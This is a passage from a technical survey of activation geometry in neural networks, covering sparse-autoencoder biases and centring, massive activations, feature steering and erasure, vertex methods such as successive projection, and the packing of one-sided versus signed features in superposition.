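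The activations need not be centred there. The network scores class i as wᵢ·h + βᵢ, where h is the last-layer activation and βᵢ is an output bias. Adding a constant vector t to every activation and subtracting wᵢ·t from each bias leaves all the scores unchanged. This is the same freedom as in the pair (a + c, b − Dc). To remove it, Alcala and colleagues drop the biases and fix all the vectors at unit length. When the number of classes k is at most one more than the number of dimensions, they prove that the vectors minimising one part of the loss sum to zero and have pairwise cosines of −1/(k − 1). With more classes, this regular simplex no longer fits and other arrangements take its place.

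A ReLU just before the output layer rules out a simplex centred on the origin, because two vectors with no negative entries cannot have a negative inner product. Class points can then be at most 90 degrees apart. If they are all orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their mean produces a regular simplex centred on the origin. So a researcher who examines only centred class means cannot tell whether the original points surrounded the origin or lay along the edges of a pointed cone, with a separate one-sided direction for each class.

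### Bias terms in sparse autoencoders

An SAE's decoder bias is its offset, but SAEs differ in how they set it and in whether the encoder uses it too. *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui et al., 2025) uses one shared bias, which the encoder subtracts from the activation before computing the latents and the decoder adds back. The bias starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate encoder and decoder biases and doesn't subtract the decoder bias from the input. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses no decoder bias. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres the activations before training, so that the latents describe variation around the average instead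 of a shared offset.

Sharing the bias b does not restrict the SAE if the encoder also has its own bias c, because W(x − b) + c equals Wx + (c − Wb), an ordinary encoder with a different bias. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from sparse coding, where the encoder bias takes the place of −Dᵀb. The SAE that Inaba and colleagues trained has no separate encoder bias, so the boundary between positive and negative inputs to each latent must pass through b. In that SAE, b determines both the reconstruction when all latents are zero and the sign of every encoder output.

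The mean is the natural offset for a linear autoencoder. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that the best biases for such an autoencoder have the same effect as subtracting the mean. That result doesn't carry over to an SAE with nonnegative coefficients, whose natural offset is the activation with every feature absent. The mean differs from that offset by Dā, the features' average total contribution.

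Suppose there are 10,000 features with random directions of unit length, each independently active on 1% of inputs at strength 1. About 100 are active at a time, so a typical activation is about 10 units from the true offset, while the mean is only about 1 unit from it. The mean is therefore a reasonable starting point for training in this example. It would be worse if the directions shared a common component, because their average contributions would add up instead of largely cancelling. The chance that an input activates none of the features is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a method can't find the offset by looking for the most common activation and has to estimate it together with the directions.

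### How large the mean is

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the mean activation in 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. They divide the length of the mean by the length of the vector of standard deviations, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, after normalising each token's activation so that differences in overall size between tokens don't hide the mean. γ is below 1 in GPT-2, about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

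A large γ affects an SAE before training starts. The encoder computes w·x for each latent, which is the sum of a constant w·μ and a varying part w·(x − μ). If the constant is very negative, no input can bring the sum above zero. The latent is then "dead", meaning it is never active, and it gets no gradient that could change its encoder weights. For random encoder weights, Simon and colleagues derive the expected share of latents that die in this way:

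P = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives about 2% dead latents for γ = 2 and 30% for γ = 8. The limit as γ grows is 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. TopK SAEs have more dead latents, because the latents most aligned with the mean fill the k places on every input. For a dictionary of 8,192 latents with k = 64, the corresponding formula gives 98% at γ = 15, and about 98% of the latents were dead in AlphaFold3 before training.

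A learnable decoder bias could fix this by moving to the mean, but it moves slowly. In synthetic data, the bias covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 training steps when γ was 5 or less, but only 50–70% in two million steps when γ was 30 or more. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps. Latents learn to reproduce the mean much faster than the bias does, which leaves little error to move the bias. A trained SAE's decoder bias may therefore be far from both the mean and the true offset, while always-active latents add the difference. The positive coefficient of such a latent isn't evidence that a feature is one-sided.

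Centring helps most where γ is large. Initialising the bias at the centre of the data reduced dead latents in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5% before training. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 8,192 latents captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one. Centring made little difference for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. These results show how well an SAE trains, but they don't show whether any model's features are one-sided.

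The synthetic data address that question more directly because Simon and colleagues knew the true features. They added a constant vector to sums of five features, drawn from 100, with coefficients of at least 0.5. At γ = 40, the average cosine between each true direction and its closest learned one was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. The mean of such data is the true offset plus about 0.065 of every feature direction. Subtracting that small extra part evidently did little harm to an SAE whose bias could still adjust.

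Language models can also have a strong common mean, depending on the model and where in the network it is measured. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked the mean while training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They report the ratio R of the mean's length to the root-mean-square length of the activations, which would be 0.71 if γ were 1. R generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In the inputs to a late feed-forward block, the cosine between the mean and the leading direction of the uncentred data approached 0.99. Almost every token was on the positive side of the mean direction, while tokens fell on both sides of the next leading direction. Without centring, a search for the strongest direction in such data would largely find the offset, with coefficients of nearly all one sign.

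Subtracting the mean also removes many extreme values. For deep layers late in training, Cao and colleagues attribute about 95% of the typical squared size of the largest 0.1% of entries to the mean. When training stores numbers in only four bits, a few large entries force a coarse scale on all the others. Plain 4-bit training of Qwen3-0.6B ended with a loss 2.70% higher than 16-bit training. Storing the mean separately reduced the gap to 1.19%.

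### An offset that only some tokens have

Subtracting one mean from every token assumes that all tokens share the same offset. But many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions, often the first. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) reports that after the model's normalisation step, the tokens with these activations converge to a nearly fixed vector whatever the input text. This vector acts like an offset but is absent from most tokens, so in the model x = b + Da it belongs among the features, as a two-state feature that is usually zero.

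Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations contribute much of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. After centring, the first principal component held 70–99.9% of it. Leaving out the first token reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first token isn't the main source of the variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues instead that massive activations contribute little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs, which would follow if every token carried them.

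A constant vector can dominate the variance even when few tokens carry it. Suppose 1% of tokens carry an extra vector of length 1,000, and ordinary variation has a typical length of 50 in other directions. The extra vector contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 to the variance and everything else contributes 2,500, so about 80% of the variance lies along the extra vector's direction. Subtracting the mean also moves each ordinary token 10 units in the opposite direction, although none of them carried the vector.

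This side effect can make centring worse than doing nothing. In four of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues studied, a few tokens with extreme activations made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. Without centring, 55% of latents in one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, were dead before training. Centring at the arithmetic mean raised this to 89%, while centring at the geometric median reduced it to zero. The median stays close to the ordinary tokens because it is much less sensitive to the extreme ones. In the other 15 models, the choice of centre made almost no difference.

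Because its dictionary is overcomplete, a TopK SAE can reproduce the dominant direction of massive activations either with one latent that points along it or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different random starts learn different sets of latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no close match in another run. Penalizing large coefficients favours well-aligned latents, because a partly aligned one needs a larger coefficient for the same effect. Adding such a penalty raised the share of those top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

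Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of recurring latents among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This procedure removes more than centring, which subtracts the same vector from every token. It subtracts each token's own component along the dominant direction, including whatever ordinary features contributed to that component.

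### Steering and erasing a feature

Adding a multiple of d to an activation has the same effect whatever the offset is, but methods that estimate d may depend on it. A common method, difference-in-means, uses labelled examples with and without a property, or from the two ends of an axis, and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The offset cancels:

(b + Dā₁) − (b + Dā₂) = D(ā₁ − ā₂)

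So centring all the data first changes nothing. Averaging only examples with the property gives a vector that includes the common offset b, which may be its largest part. Subtracting a general mean from that vector removes b.

Erasing a feature requires choosing which value along its direction counts as zero. Linear erasure removes the whole component of x along a unit direction d, leaving x − (d·x)d, so every activation ends up on the plane through the origin perpendicular to d. Affine erasure measures the component from the mean μ instead, leaving x − (d·(x − μ))d, so every activation ends up on the parallel plane through μ. The two results differ by the constant vector (d·μ)d, which can be large when the mean is large. Affine erasure leaves the average activation unchanged and avoids shifting every input by this same vector.

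But a feature's average state can differ from its absence. If d is at right angles to the other feature directions, affine erasure sets the coefficient to its mean. For the feature active on 1% of inputs, the mean is 0.01, which is close to absent. For a signed feature that is equally often −1 and +1, the mean is 0, the midpoint. For a one-sided feature active at strength 1 on half of all inputs, the mean is 0.5, so erasure leaves the feature half present. The last two features have the same centred coefficients apart from a factor of two, so we can't tell from the centred activations alone whether the erased state is the neutral midpoint of a signed feature or a one-sided feature at half strength.

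## When can feature directions be read off the extreme points of the data?

When the offset is zero and the nonnegative coefficients sum to one, an input that activates a single feature sits at a corner of the convex hull of the feature directions. Vertex methods therefore search the data for extreme points, which are points that are not weighted averages of other points, and take them as the feature directions. These methods don't need labels or a guess about what the features represent.

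### Pure examples

The simplest vertex methods find a corner only if some input lies there. Separability is the assumption that every feature has at least one pure input, on which no other feature is active. In remote sensing, a pure input is a pixel that covers a single material. In topic modelling, *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) assumes that each topic has an anchor word, which has probability at least p in that topic and zero in all the others. "Soccer" could be an anchor word for sports because it appears in sports articles and hardly ever elsewhere. The data points are words, each described by the documents it occurs in. An anchor word may be missing from most documents on its topic, and a vocabulary of thousands of words needs only one for each of perhaps 50 to 100 topics.

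Tran, Liu and Donnat (2023), in *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding*, consider the assumption safer for research papers, which use many specialised words, than for high-school essays, which have generic vocabulary and overlapping topics.

Separability is a stronger assumption for activations, because many features may be active on every token. In the earlier example of 10,000 features that are each independently active on 1% of inputs, the chance that an input activates exactly one feature is about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so no real data set would contain such an input.

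Where pure examples exist, a direct search can find them. Fu and colleagues describe testing each data point to see how closely a weighted average of the other points can match it. An error remains only if the point is a corner. With N points, this means solving N optimisation problems with N − 1 unknowns each, which is far too slow for millions of tokens.

### Successive projection, step by step

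The successive projection algorithm is much cheaper. Araújo and colleagues introduced it to analyse chemical spectra, according to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024). It repeats two steps:

1. Pick the longest vector in the data.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the picked one.

Suppose the true directions are d₁ = (3, 0, 0), d₂ = (2, 2, 0) and d₃ = (−1, 1, 2). The data contain one pure input for each direction and two even mixtures. The table gives each vector's length at the start and after each subtraction.

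| Activation | Coefficients | Length at start | After first pick | After second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | **3.00** | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2.83 | 2.00 | **1.79** |
| (−1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 2.45 | **2.24** | 0 |
| (2.5, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| (0.5, 1.5, 1) | (0, ½, ½) | 1.87 | 1.80 | 0.89 |

The algorithm first picks (3, 0, 0). Subtracting each vector's component along it sets every first entry to zero. The pure input for d₃ is now the longest, at 2.24. The one for d₂ was longer at the start, but much of d₂ lies along d₁, so the subtraction shortened it more. After the second subtraction, the pure input for d₂ is the longest. One more subtraction reduces all five vectors to zero, and the algorithm stops. It returns the three activations it picked, in their original form. Least squares then gives the coefficients of every input.

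The mixture (2.5, 1, 0) starts out longer than one of the pure inputs, but it is never the longest vector at any step. An average of several vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, and it is always shorter when the vectors are linearly independent. This stays true after each subtraction because subtraction turns the picked direction into zero and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so the remaining vectors are still mixtures of the remaining directions with the same weights.

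*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) proves that the algorithm recovers every direction exactly from noiseless data if each feature has a pure input, the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to at most one on every input, and the directions are linearly independent. The directions may have negative entries, as d₃ does. The sum may be less than one because this only adds a corner at the origin, which is never the longest vector.

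The limit on the sum of the coefficients depends on their units, because the vector for a feature's direction can have any length. If we scale each vector to equal the strongest input in which only that feature is active, that input has a coefficient of 1. The condition is then that no input's coefficients may sum to more than 1, which limits how strongly features can be active together.

With noise, accuracy depends on how close the directions are to being linearly dependent. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, measure this by K, the length of the longest direction divided by the smallest singular value of D. If the noise on each activation has length at most ε, and ε is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most a constant times εK². For three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.99, K is 10, so the error can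 be on the order of 100 times the noise. They prove that no better general bound exists for three or more directions. However, the first run's picks can be used to stretch the data so that the directions become nearly orthogonal, and a second run on the stretched data has an error of order εK.

A large component that all directions share, such as the strong common mean of some layers, makes the directions nearly parallel and K large. Outliers are also a problem, because a single extreme activation is the longest vector in the data. In a language model with massive activations, the first picks would probably be tokens that carry them. Gillis and Vavasis suggest extracting a few extra vectors, computing all the coefficients, and discarding the vectors with the smallest total coefficients, since a true outlier accounts for little besides itself. A massive activation that recurs on many tokens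 could have a large enough total to be kept.

### When no input is pure

If the data never reach the corners, we can still try to infer where the corners are. In 1994, Craig proposed finding the smallest-volume simplex that encloses all the data. He argued that this simplex is the true one if the activations spread far enough towards the corners. Fu and colleagues formulate this as minimising det(DᵀD), which measures the volume, subject to x = Da, where the coefficients in a are nonnegative and sum to one for every input.

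Suppose there are three features and every input activates exactly two of them, with coefficients s and 1 − s, where s is at least ½, so no data point is pure. If all six combinations occur, the data points form a hexagon inside the triangle of feature directions. At s = 0.75, that triangle is the smallest that encloses the hexagon, so minimum-volume fitting recovers the true directions. At s = 0.6, an upside-down triangle with 64% of the area also encloses the hexagon, so the fit returns wrong directions, such as 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂ − 0.2d₃. The two triangles have equal area at s = ⅔, so the fit recovers the true directions only when s is above that value.

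The general requirement is the sufficiently scattered condition. For m features, consider the coefficient vectors a that satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ ≥ √(m − 1) · ‖a‖

These vectors form a round cone that touches each face of the set of nonnegative vectors. Where the coefficients sum to one, the cone's cross-section is the largest ball that fits inside the simplex. With three features, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle. The condition requires the cone generated by the observed coefficients to contain this round cone. It also requires that the generated cone not fit inside any rotated copy of the set of nonnegative vectors, except copies that only reorder the features. At s = ⅔, the hexagon contains the circle but also fits inside the upside-down triangle, so it meets only the first requirement.

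Fu and colleagues report a proof that minimum-volume fitting recovers the directions when this condition holds and the directions are linearly independent. Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. But in simulations with random coefficients, the condition almost always held once each of the m features was absent from at least m − 1 inputs. Sparse features easily meet that requirement. Sparsity can therefore make up for the lack of pure inputs, but only when there are no more features than dimensions.

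Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman proposed in 1994, summarises a data set by k extreme examples, called archetypes, whether or not a simplex generated the data. The researcher chooses k, and the method finds the archetypes whose weighted averages reproduce the data with the smallest squared error. Each archetype must itself be a weighted average of data points. If every corner has a pure input and k equals the number of corners, the fit is perfect only when the archetypes are the corners. If a corner has no pure input, no archetype can reach it, because archetypes can't leave the convex hull of the data. In the hexagon example, six archetypes fit perfectly, but each is a mixture of two features. Minimum-volume fitting can place its corners outside the data, but it assumes that a simplex is the right shape.

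### Signed coefficients

Suppose now that coefficients can take either sign and that their absolute values sum to at most one. Successive projection still works on the resulting symmetric polytope, because the argument about length carries over:

‖a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ‖ ≤ |a₁|‖d₁‖ + … + |aₘ|‖dₘ‖ ≤ the length of the longest direction

With linearly independent directions, only an input with a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1 or −1, can reach this maximum. The longest vector is therefore a feature direction or its negative, and subtracting components along either one has the same effect. The data need only one such input per feature, with either sign. The algorithm recovers the line each feature lies on but not the feature's sign, which is a convention in a signed model.

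One robust variant of successive projection discards sign information by design. It first rescales the space using the smallest origin-centred ellipsoid that contains the data. Fu and colleagues point out that this ellipsoid also contains the mirror image −x of every activation x. Adding all the mirror images to the data would therefore not change the rescaling.

When coefficients are signed, the limit has to apply to the sum of their absolute values. If the coefficients only have to sum to one, then (2, −1) is allowed, and 2d₁ − d₂ lies outside the segment between d₁ and d₂. Larger coefficients give points further out in both directions, so the set of possible activations has no corners.

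Minimum-volume fitting also has a counterpart for signed features. Tatli and Erdogan (2022), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, choose a polytope for the coefficients in advance, then look for the coefficients that spread out most widely inside it, as measured by the determinant of their correlation matrix. Their condition for recovery is that the convex hull of the true coefficients contains the largest ellipsoid that fits in the polytope, with a restriction on where the two may touch. The polytopes for which they prove recovery, up to order, sign and scale, include the set of signed coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most one, and recovery doesn't require pure inputs.

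A further theorem, by Hu and Huang, drops the limit on individual inputs. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, restate it. The method minimises the volume of D while limiting the sum of each feature's absolute coefficients over the whole data set. That limit only sets the length of each direction. To state the condition for recovery, scale the true coefficients so that each feature's absolute values sum to one over the data. Then every vector v must satisfy

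Σ |v·a| ≥ ‖v‖

where the sum runs over all inputs, and the two sides may be equal only if v has at most one nonzero entry.

Suppose two features each have strength 1 when active, with positive and negative signs equally common and independent between the features. The condition holds if they are never active together. It fails if they always are, because the activations are then ±(d₁ + d₂) and ±(d₁ − d₂), and a dictionary made of the sum and the difference needs only one active feature per input. With partial overlap, the condition holds as long as less than 2 − √2, or about 59%, of each feature's activity coincides with the other's, so the signed features here are identified by being active separately often enough.

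### Features that are active together

Limiting each coefficient separately, as for detectors with a maximum reading, does not guarantee that successive projection will recover the feature directions. Suppose the directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the data contain an input that fully activates each feature alone and one that fully activates both. The algorithm first picks the combined activation, (1, 1), because it is the longest, with length 1.41. It then subtracts each activation's component along (1, 1), which shortens both single-feature activations to 0.71, and picks either one. It therefore returns one feature direction and the sum of the two, even though the data contain each direction on its own.

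Joint activity can cause the error even when it is rare, because a single input is enough. Weaker joint activity doesn't always cause it. When the directions are orthonormal, an activation has the same length as its coefficient vector. Two features at strength 0.6 then give a length of about 0.85, which is below 1 even though the coefficients sum to 1.2. The limit on the sum is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

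The corners of such data are on/off combinations of features, so a method designed for a simplex will return these combinations as if they were single features. A method designed for a box can still recover the directions. Tatli and Erdogan also prove recovery when each coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and when each lies between −1 and 1, provided that the data again spread widely through the box and the directions are linearly independent. Strong joint activity therefore rules out successive projection, but the directions may still be identifiable.

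### Totals without a limit

If the sum of the nonnegative coefficients has no limit, the activations lie in a cone, and the longest one may be a strong mixture of features. With the same two directions and the data (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 4), successive projection picks (5, 4) first. The usual remedy is to rescale each activation so that its coefficients sum to one. Gillis and Vavasis divide each vector by the sum of its absolute entries. This turns (5, 4) into about (0.56, 0.44), which lies between the two pure inputs.

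Fu and colleagues note that dividing in this way fails when directions have negative entries. Suppose d₁ = (1, 1) and d₂ = (1, −1). Rescaling turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The mixture d₁ + d₂ = (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), which lies outside the segment between the rescaled directions and farther from the origin than either, because the second entries cancelled and made the divisor too small.

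Dividing by an inner product w·x, as described earlier for pointed cones, avoids the problem. With w = (1, 0), the three vectors become (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), so the mixture again lies between the other two. This method requires a pointed cone, which linearly independent directions always generate. It can therefore fail only when the directions are linearly dependent, as they must be in superposition.

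Noise is a practical concern even for a pointed cone. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) warn in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* that rescaling can amplify noise. Tran and colleagues remove rare words from their data because dividing by those words' small, noisy counts scatters the points.

Rescaling also requires the right apex. With d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) as before, but an unnoticed offset of (1, 1), an input with only the first feature active at strength t gives (1 + t, 1). Dividing by the sum of the entries gives (0.67, 0.33) for t = 1 and (0.8, 0.2) for t = 3, so inputs that contain only the first feature no longer rescale to the same point. If 3 is the greatest strength in the data, successive projection returns (0.8, 0.2), which is 14° away from d₁.

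An offset does less harm when the coefficients sum to exactly one, because every corner then moves with the data. If they sum to at most one, the offset also moves the corner at the origin, which is the activation with no active features. After centring, that activation may be longer than some pure inputs, and the algorithm can select it as a feature.

Some methods avoid rescaling. Fu and colleagues fix each feature's total over the whole data set, instead of the total on each input, in a version of minimum-volume fitting. This recovers the feature directions if they are linearly independent and the nonnegative coefficients are sufficiently scattered, even if the directions have negative entries. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for recovering topics from counts of how often words occur together, without requiring anchor words. The version for activations still treats the origin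 as the apex, so it requires an estimate of the offset first.

### More directions than dimensions

Successive projection cannot recover every feature in superposition, where a layer has more features than dimensions. Each pick removes one dimension from the data, so the algorithm can return at most n features in n dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional layer with 32,768 features, that is at most one feature in eight.

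When the coefficients sum to exactly one, a small change to successive projection lets it recover one more direction. Barbarino and Gillis illustrate this with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which form a triangle around the origin. Ordinary successive projection picks (−1, −1) and then one of the others. Removing those two components leaves every vector at zero, so it cannot find the third direction. The translated version subtracts the first pick from every data point, instead of subtracting each point's component along it. The other two corners become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are linearly independent, so two ordinary picks recover them.

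To find more directions than there are dimensions, a method has to stop removing whole dimensions. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) changes the second step. After each pick, the algorithm finds the point nearest to each activation in the convex hull of the origin and all the picks so far, then subtracts that point from the activation. For the triangle, the first pick is again (−1, −1). The nearest point to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the segment from the origin to (−1, −1) is the origin, so both keep their full length and the algorithm finds all three directions.

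Such a method can work only if each direction lies outside the convex hull of the origin and the other directions. Otherwise a pure input looks the same as a mixture. Distinct unit vectors always meet this condition, however many there are. A unit vector d has an inner product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with the origin or any other unit vector. Any weighted average of those other points also has an inner product with d below 1, so it can't equal d. All five corners of the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned in two dimensions are therefore recoverable, if each feature has a pure input and the coefficients sum to at most one. Successive projection finds two of them, the translated version finds three, and Gillis's version finds all five.

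The two algorithms differ most clearly on antipodal pairs. If d and −d belong to different one-sided features, ordinary successive projection returns one of them, and the subtraction erases the other. In Gillis's version, the nearest point to −d on the segment from the origin to d is the origin, so −d keeps its full length and the algorithm can pick it later. The same happens if d is a single signed feature with pure inputs at both ends, so Gillis's version returns that feature as two directions. This is sign splitting again, and we can't tell from the corners alone whether one feature or two produced them.

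All of this depends on the limit on the sum of the coefficients. Without it, the directions generate a cone, which has extreme rays instead of corners. An extreme ray is an edge of the cone that no nonnegative combination of other rays can produce. If the directions positively span the space, the cone fills the whole space and has no extreme rays. This test therefore can't distinguish the pentagon's five directions from any other direction in the plane.

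### Which assumption each method depends on

| Method | Pure inputs | Limit on coefficients | Signs | Most directions in n dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive projection | required | absolute values sum to at most one on each input | either | n |
| Translated version | required | sum to one on each input | nonnegative | n + 1 |
| Gillis's nonnegative version | required | sum to at most one on each input | nonnegative; signed features split in two | no fixed limit |
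| Minimum-volume simplex | not required if sufficiently scattered | sum to one on each input | nonnegative | n |
| Minimum volume with fixed feature totals | not required if sufficiently scattered | none on each input | nonnegative | n |
| Hu and Huang's method | not required if often active separately | none on each input | either | n |
| Archetypal analysis | required to find the true corners | sum to one on each input | nonnegative | chosen by the researcher |

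Successive projection depends less on nonnegativity than its usual statement suggests. It relies on the pure inputs and the limit on the total, and both conditions have signed versions. Minimum-volume fitting with fixed feature totals does need nonnegativity, because it places no limit on individual inputs, which leaves the faces of the cone as the data's only boundaries. Hu and Huang's method has no such boundaries and relies instead on features being active separately.

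In superposition, the methods that can return more than n + 1 directions need pure inputs, which activate only one feature each, and a limit on the sum of each input's coefficients. A layer whose tokens each activate dozens of features, at strengths that vary freely, meets neither condition. Its feature directions may still be identifiable, but a method would have to find them from the sparsity of the coefficients rather than the outer shape of the data.

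## How many one-sided or signed features can share a space and still be recovered?

Sparse activity can let a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, but how many more depends partly on the signs of the coefficients. The smallest example is the antipodal pair from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which stores two one-sided features in a single dimension. Their directions are 1 and −1, so the activation is

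x = a₁ − a₂

and the network reads the two features back as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

If a₁ = 0.8 and the second feature is inactive, the readings are correct at 0.8 and 0. If a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.3, the activation is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Both are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two coefficients. Recovery is therefore exact unless both features are active.

Storing features this way fails if coefficients can be negative. For example, a₁ = −0.5 gives the same activation as a₂ = 0.5, so the network recovers the second feature instead of the first.

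The toy data's coefficients are nonnegative and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, so we can calculate when sharing a dimension reduces error. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the pair's expected squared error, summed over both features, is p²/3. Storing one feature and guessing the average for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore gives the lower error when p is below 4/7. The pair's error is about nine times smaller at p = 0.1 and four times larger at p = 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between these solutions as the features' sparsity and relative importance change.

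Two one-sided features can point in opposite directions without any loss if they are never active together. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on mutually exclusive features, the networks gave them opposite directions. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions where there was room. A pair of opposite directions in a trained network may therefore represent two separate features that rarely or never occur together, rather than the positive and negative values of one signed feature.

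### Packing points and packing lines

Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, all directions have unit length, and the readout has no bias. A linear readout of any other feature should be zero, but it equals the inner product of the two features' directions. The squared error is the same whether this inner product is positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so only positive inner products cause errors.

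Choosing feature directions is a packing problem. One-sided features are points on a sphere, and two points don't interfere if they are at least 90° apart. Signed features are lines through the origin, because d and −d represent the same feature. Two lines can be at most 90° apart, and they interfere at any smaller angle.

A space with n dimensions has room for n mutually perpendicular lines, one for each signed feature. One-sided features correspond to directions instead, and Alcala and colleagues cite a bound by Rankin that at most 2n directions can have no positive inner product between any two of them. Taking both ends of n perpendicular lines reaches this limit, so when no interference is allowed, the space can hold exactly twice as many one-sided features as signed ones.

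The pentagon places five features in two dimensions, one more than the limit of four. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an inner product of 0.31. An output bias of −0.31 would cancel this interference, but it would also erase any feature weaker than 0.31. Signed features would interfere much more, because five lines in a plane can't all be more than 36° apart, so at least one pair must have an absolute inner product of at least 0.81.

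If some interference is allowed, a space can still hold at least twice as many one-sided features as signed ones. Given any set of lines whose inner products are at most ε in absolute value, the ends of the lines form a set of twice as many points whose inner products are at most ε. But Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the number of lines that fit grows at least exponentially in ε²n, so a slightly larger ε can make more difference than this factor of two.

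Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature used:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to unit length, and the sum includes dᵢ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The scores clustered at values that match regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes didn't interfere with each other.

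Over a wide range of sparsity, features used an average of about half a dimension each. This matches a packing of 2n points in n dimensions, or 60 features in 30 dimensions. Pentagons and antiprisms, which have some positive inner products, use less than half a dimension per feature. Elhage and colleagues caution that such regular geometry may be partly specific to their toy model.

### The same arrangement for classes

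The theory of neural collapse leads to the same packing. With at most n + 1 classes, the class points form a regular simplex. Alcala and colleagues study n + 2 to 2n classes, with the same unit vectors and no biases, in a limit where only the narrowest margin between a correct and an incorrect class matters. The best sets of class vectors are then exactly those in which no two vectors have a positive inner product. With 2n classes, the only such arrangement is n perpendicular antipodal pairs.

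The proof uses the distance from each class vector w to the convex hull of the others. If none of the others has a positive inner product with w, they all lie on or beyond the plane through the origin perpendicular to w, so their hull is at least 1 unit away from w. Alcala and colleagues show that no arrangement in this range can give every vector a larger distance.

With fewer than 2n classes, several arrangements are equally good in this limit. Away from the limit, the best arrangement depends on the temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the loss is computed. For six classes in four dimensions, a low temperature favours a tetrahedron and a perpendicular antipodal pair, while a high temperature favours two triangles in perpendicular planes. The toy networks combined the same kinds of shape.

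However, this result concerns class means, not feature coefficients. Each input belongs to exactly one class, so the two members of a pair never occur together and their strengths don't vary, which makes this the easiest case for antipodal storage. The theorems also describe the best solutions of a simplified loss rather than trained networks, and they don't cover language models, whose output classes far outnumber their dimensions.

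### Coherence and restricted isometry

A good packing keeps one active feature from looking like another, but a layer usually has many active features at once. Suppose we know the dictionary D, with directions of unit length, and want to recover a code a with at most k nonzero coefficients from x = Da. A classical measure is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. If

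k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other code with at most k nonzero coefficients, of any sign, gives the same activation.

To see why, suppose two such codes did give the same activation. Their difference z would have at most 2k nonzero entries and satisfy Dz = 0. Let zᵢ be the entry of z with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of Dz = 0 with dᵢ gives

zᵢ = −Σ zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other entries, of which at most 2k − 1 are nonzero. The right side is at most (2k − 1)μ|zᵢ| in absolute value, so two codes can exist only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1.

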